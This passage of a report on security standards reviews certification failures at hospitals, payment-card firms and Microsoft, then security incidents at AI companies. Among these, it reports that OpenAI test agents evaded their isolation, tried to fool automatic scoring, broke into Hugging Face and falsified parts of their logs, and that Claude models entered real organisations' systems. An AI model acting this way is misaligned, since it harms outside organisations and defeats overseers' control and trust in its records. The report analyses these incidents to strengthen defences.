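Kwon and Johnson later found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested after one, but that the benefit was smaller when regulation had forced the investment. This may be because hospitals under regulatory pressure buy what satisfies the inspector instead of starting with their own weak points.

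The main weakness of the 2013 study is that its compliance data reflect how compliant hospitals believed they were. Also, many hospital breaches involve lost laptops or careless staff, not organised theft. The results suggest that a general standard may help an AI developer's smaller suppliers more than it helps the developer, which probably already has an experienced security team. They don't rule out that the developer would benefit from a standard written for threats its team hasn't dealt with.

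### Weaknesses that remain after full compliance

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked what could go wrong at an organisation that follows a security standard exactly and does nothing more. They read three US documents line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and one of the electricity industry's standards for critical infrastructure. They found 148 problems, then asked four people with long experience of these standards to check 49 of them.

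| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems checked | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

"Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice, not that it had led to a theft. Stevens and colleagues gave priority to the most serious of the 148 problems, so the 36 confirmations don't imply that three-quarters of them all are real. The grid expert called most of the problems plausible instead of confirming them, possibly because he had helped write the grid standards and found it hard to ignore companion documents that cover some of the gaps.

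Organisations could avoid many of these problems by using common sense, and some do. New York City's cyber security agency, for example, had safeguards that went beyond the tax rules. But all four experts had seen auditors use the documents as checklists, and an organisation short of money may do only what the checklist requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up study of the measures organisations add to fill such gaps.

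Several of the problems could easily recur in an AI standard. The tax rules let technicians restore a backup without first checking whether an attacker had altered it. The same gap in an AI standard could let a developer resume training from an altered checkpoint. The tax rules also required a list of authorised devices but did not require anyone to compare it with the devices actually connected, so an unauthorised device could go unnoticed or even be added to the list. A register of places where weights are stored would have the same flaw if nobody searched for forgotten copies. The grid standard only required operators to keep logs for 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for years.

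Some rules discouraged good security. Under the card standard, assessors made extra checks only if a company had certain optional protections, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing the protections. Grid companies faced fines of up to $1 million a day, sometimes for faults they had reported themselves. According to the grid expert, most operators didn't want to collect their logs on a separate machine, partly because they could be fined over that machine too. If AI developers faced similar penalties, they might avoid looking for extra copies of their weights. A regulator could reduce this risk by waiving fines for problems that a company finds, reports and fixes promptly.

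The grid expert also worried that attackers could use public information to identify the plants of smaller power producers, which had to follow fewer rules. AI proposals also set different levels of protection, so a public list of every site's level would help attackers find the least protected site that holds a copy of the model they want. A developer could tell its regulator the details and publish only whether an assessor had approved the site.

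Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the tax authority and received only automatic replies. The card industry was more responsive and changed how the next version of its standard treated separated parts of a network. Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI standard will need a way to report it and get a response at any time of year, not only during a 60-day comment period.

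These findings apply to AI better than the insurance data do. A missing deadline or an unclear responsibility weakens a standard against any attacker, and a well-resourced attacker has more time to find the gap.

### How often do assessors miss flaws?

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six commercial services that check compliance, priced from about $250 to $2,995 a year. They built an online shop into which they could insert 35 kinds of flaw, 29 of which a remote scan should in principle be able to find, and paid the services to scan it. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Some detected a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet, and certified the shop anyway.

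Rahaman and colleagues also ran their own tool on 1,203 online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The tool may have made some mistakes, and a violation doesn't mean that anyone broke in. Six services is also a small sample, and they may have improved since the test. Rahaman and colleagues couldn't test the on-site audits that the largest merchants need, so the results apply more to cheap automated checks than to a week-long visit by an experienced auditor.

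Even a perfect remote scan couldn't have found the other six flaws, which were in how the shop stored passwords and card numbers. Similarly, an assessor of an AI data centre would need inside access to examine checkpoints, encryption keys and approval rules.

The experiment would be worth repeating for AI. Before accrediting auditors, a government could build a small mock cluster with planted faults, such as a forgotten checkpoint or a copying command that works with one approval instead of two, and see which auditors find them. This would identify poor auditors before a theft occurs. It would work less well at SL4 and SL5, because whoever planted the faults would need to know which weaknesses a state would exploit.

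Specialist laboratories also miss flaws. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed a flaw, known as ROCA, in security chips made by Infineon. Software on the chips generated encryption keys from prime numbers with a hidden pattern, so anyone who had the public half of a key could calculate the secret half with far less computing than should have been needed. The researchers estimated that breaking a common type of key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Chips with the flaw had passed evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, and FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the standard that the SL5 draft requires for encryption devices. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years, and Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

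Certified hardware can also fail against simple physical attacks. Researchers at Cambridge University showed in 2008 that they could use a paper clip to tap a certified card terminal and record customers' card details and PINs. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) trace most of the banking industry's certification standards to a 1970 report on protecting classified information in shared computers.

People remember these cases because certification failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails or whether uncertified products are worse. But they support the SL5 draft's rule that traffic must pass through encryption devices from two manufacturers. That rule would have limited the damage from a flaw like ROCA, unless both manufacturers had bought the same chip.

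### Two breaches at certified companies

Auditors certified the US retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013. Two months later, as Stevens and colleagues recount, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the company. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, moved through the internal network, and installed software on the tills to copy card data.

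The standard required systems that detect intrusions and alert staff, and Target had them. According to a 2014 report by staff of a US Senate committee, Target appears to have missed several automatic warnings and failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. The standard didn't require companies to separate their networks. A company that did separate them could apply the rules only to the part with card data, so the rest could be much less secure. The card industry changed this rule after Stevens and colleagues criticised it.

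An auditor in September could have confirmed that the alarms worked, but not that staff would act on them in November. An AI standard should therefore also require a test of the response, such as setting off a realistic alarm without warning the staff on duty. Supporters of a standard can argue that a company which ignores its alarms no longer complies, so the breach doesn't count against the standard. They may be right, but that would also mean customers can't rely on a two-month-old certificate. The case is relevant to SL3 because the thieves were criminals who got in through a supplier. Criminals might enter a data centre the same way, through the company that maintains its cooling.

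States have also breached certified companies. In 2023, a hacking group associated with China used a Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. It gained access to the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. At the time, Microsoft's cloud services held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and FedRAMP approval.

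The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attackers used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired years earlier. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused an outage in 2021. A separate software error let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open the mailboxes of government customers. Microsoft couldn't establish how the attackers had obtained the key, and the State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The board called the intrusion "preventable" and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors (quoted in Schneier, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024).

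FedRAMP includes SC-12, NIST's control on managing encryption keys, which lets each organisation set its own rules for storing and destroying keys, so an organisation could comply by following a weak rule. Microsoft's consumer key may also have been outside the systems that FedRAMP assessors examined. The public record doesn't make clear whether Microsoft broke a requirement or the requirements were too loose. An AI overlay could avoid this doubt by setting a maximum age for any key that protects model weights and by covering every system whose keys could unlock those weights.

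This is only one case, but it is closer than any of the surveys or scans to the threat that the AI proposals address. It suggests that basic controls matter even against a capable state, which will use an old key or a forgotten account if that works. Fixing such errors would force the state to try something harder, though with enough time it might still succeed.

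## What do incidents and tests at AI companies show about security there?

AI companies have had security breaches, though no public case appears to involve a foreign state or crime syndicate copying the weights of a leading model. Many of the known leaks came from people with some legitimate access, such as employees, customers and contractors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests.

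| When | Asset | Route | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google's designs for AI chips and data centres | An engineer uploaded files to a personal account | Proven in court, appeal pending |
| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Someone posted a download link on a public forum | Proven, since anyone could download the files |
| Early 2023 | Details of OpenAI's technology | An intruder entered a staff forum | Press reports |
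| January 2024 | Weights of a Mistral model | A customer's employee leaked them | Confirmed by Mistral's chief executive |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's chat records and secret keys | A database open to the internet | Shown by security researchers |
| August 2025 | xAI's confidential files | A departing engineer allegedly copied them | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Before February 2026 | The abilities of Anthropic's Claude models | Fraudulent accounts collected answers | Alleged by Anthropic |
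| April 2026 | Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Outsiders used a contractor's login | Press reports, with an inquiry by Anthropic |
| April–July 2026 | Other organisations' data and credentials | AI agents got out of test environments | Admitted by the developers |

People fear that a state will steal a leading model's weights, or that an AI model will escape by copying its own weights, but no one has yet publicly proved that either has happened.

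### Leaks from people who already had access

Meta offered the LLaMA weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. A Mistral model also appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

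In both cases, the developer had chosen to give other people the weights, so stronger physical or network security at its own data centre would have made no difference. To help, a standard would have had to cover every organisation that received a copy, or require the developer to let outsiders use the model without giving them the weights.

The best-documented theft involved designs rather than model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

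According to the original indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files before uploading them. Google reportedly found the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a new company. Limiting access to people who need the files wouldn't have stopped him, because his job gave him access. Google needed to notice large transfers to a private account while they were happening.

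According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Ding also had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he promoted his company in China. Badge records alone don't show who carried the badge, so a standard should also require checking that person's identity, at least for sensitive rooms.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company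 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US government nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The courts have established theft by an insider, but not an operation by a state. On RAND's scale, Ding fits OC3, the category of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop.

Less is known about the intrusion at OpenAI. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* relays a New York Times report that someone entered an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder apparently took details of how its AI was designed, but no training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had leaked. The newspaper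 reported the breach more than a year later.

In the Mythos case, outsiders reportedly reached an Anthropic model through a supplier. Anthropic considered the model too risky to release publicly because of its hacking abilities, according to *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026). The outsiders reportedly belonged to an online forum, one of whose members worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor.

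Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off the group's access, which it couldn't have done if the group had its own copy. But the group had reportedly used the model regularly, so a limit on who may use a dangerous model can fail if any company testing it has weak login checks.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the weight file. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

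| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools |

The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. A developer copying Claude can train a model on both the reasoning and the answer, which teaches it more than the answer alone. Other prompts asked Claude to score answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use these scores as rewards when training its own model.

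If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. A public service sending 10 million tokens per second would produce that many in less than half an hour. In the earlier example, the weights of a trillion-parameter model were as large as 500 billion tokens. The copier takes about 3% as much data, and the data leaves through the same route as answers to paying customers. A cap that made the weight file take 93 days to send would make these answers take only three.

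The result is an imitation, not an exact copy. The copier still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. Anthropic says the campaigns required advanced chips and cites this as a reason for export controls.

Encryption and two-person approval don't help, because the developer is deliberately sending out the answers. Checking who receives them is difficult. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around this with large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. In response, Anthropic uses software to detect coordinated activity, checks education, research and start-up accounts more strictly, and shares information with other developers. Stricter checks can inconvenience honest customers, such as a company that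 sends thousands of similar requests to sort its documents.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attribution, based on internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's public product plans. These details make the accusation more credible, but only Anthropic and its partners can examine the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and wants stricter export controls. It attributes their progress partly to such copying but has published no test of how much the copying improved their models.

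### When the company's own model is the intruder

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But they found weaknesses in an internal service for installing software, used the service to exchange messages, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face.

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that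 it found no sign of tampering with the public models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

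| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | In place, but the agents found a way around it | Missing, and nobody had verified it |
| Live monitoring | Available, but not running on these tests | Not running on these tests |
| Response to warnings | A team saw early signs in May, but those who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp their importance | No warning until the review in July |
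| First to notice the break-ins | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models | Anthropic; the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |

OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too favourable, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors. But the tests clearly ran without protections that the company already used elsewhere. A standard should therefore require monitoring and isolation wherever a model runs, including in test environments and at suppliers.

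Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. Previously, it had generally checked a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Sampling is a poor way to find failures this rare, especially when a single one can harm another organisation. An assessor could instead ask the company to prove before each test that a machine inside the test environment can't reach an outside address.

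Irregular's part in the incident shows the risk of relying on expertise. The company specialises in testing AI security, yet neither it nor Anthropic checked a basic setting. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. RAND recommends two independent layers even at SL3.

Most of the standards discussed so far assume that the intruder is a person or works for one. RAND sorts attackers by staff, time and money. NIST's rules on insiders deal mainly with employees, and the SL5 draft leaves measures against AI models themselves for later. The incident practices that US agencies published in October 2026 are a first attempt to address AI models as intruders.

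Many existing controls work against an AI agent as well as a person. Blocking a connection stops both, and so does allowing a server to run only approved software. But background checks, employment contracts and the threat of prison don't work on an agent. Speed also matters, because OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of servers the next day. When one of its most serious alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

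Agents can also falsify the record of what they did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which an agent had made one command look like another. A standard that requires logs should also require the operator to record them on a system the agent can't alter.

### How secure are the companies now?

Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force gave one of the few estimates that use RAND's levels. In her May 2025 talk, she said that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. Her estimate is informed by her work with many of the companies, but she gave no scores and described no tests.

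She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids that, so a company where this happened hadn't fully met SL2. Some of her details may be unreliable. For example, she called the files taken from Google "classified", while the Justice Department calls them confidential.

Developers describe their security in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included more than 100 controls, among them two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on outbound bandwidth. These disclosures cover the right subjects, but a reader can't tell how high the bandwidth limit is or whether anyone has tested it.

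Companies can reveal more in statements they make after an incident. Anthropic's August 2026 post lists improvements from a security effort that began in April. The company made its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests at least some hadn't done so before. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

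In the October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers" who try to steal its model weights, but can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks slow down work, and planned to run some finished models in isolation soon. It hasn't published the measurements, which would help settle how much SL5 hinders researchers.

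The public version of the roadmap omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust.

Outside ratings don't establish whether a company is secure, because they rely largely on what companies disclose. In July 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published grades from a panel of experts. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The panel judged safety in general, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. It didn't try to break into the companies' systems, so a good grade is not evidence that a company's model weights are secure.

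Even invited investigators see only part of what happened. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and could remove confidential details. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. But the team had to have AI agents do much of the reading, and it said these were often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

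Members of Congress have also had to rely on a company's own account of its incidents. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, they object that the earliest of these went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has conceded that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" about misbehaviour this severe.

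### What secret thefts would hide

A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the leakers shared the files. Ding was caught partly because he was trying to attract investors. A spy who copied the weights for a government laboratory would do neither, and the developer might never notice the theft.

The lack of a known theft by a state is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 73% chance that three thefts had all stayed secret. Nobody knows the real chance of disclosure, so the public record isn't enough to estimate how often such thefts happen.

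Comparing companies by their known incidents would also be misleading, because Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its test records, and other developers may not have looked.

The cases are more useful for deciding what a standard should contain. They involve copies held by customers, a contractor's login, uploads that went unnoticed, an internet connection nobody checked and warnings that didn't reach the right people. Existing catalogues have controls for most of these, but often a company hadn't applied a control where it was needed, or nobody had verified it. A standard can address this by explicitly covering suppliers and test environments and by requiring regular checks.

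None of the cases shows whether RAND's SL3 controls would have worked, because RAND published the detailed set after these incidents and no developer had claimed to meet it. They reveal even less about SL4 and SL5, because no known attack on an AI company's weights involved a state using its best methods. Confidential reports to a government agency, including reports of thefts that have not yet harmed anyone, would give people writing standards better evidence than the cases that become public.
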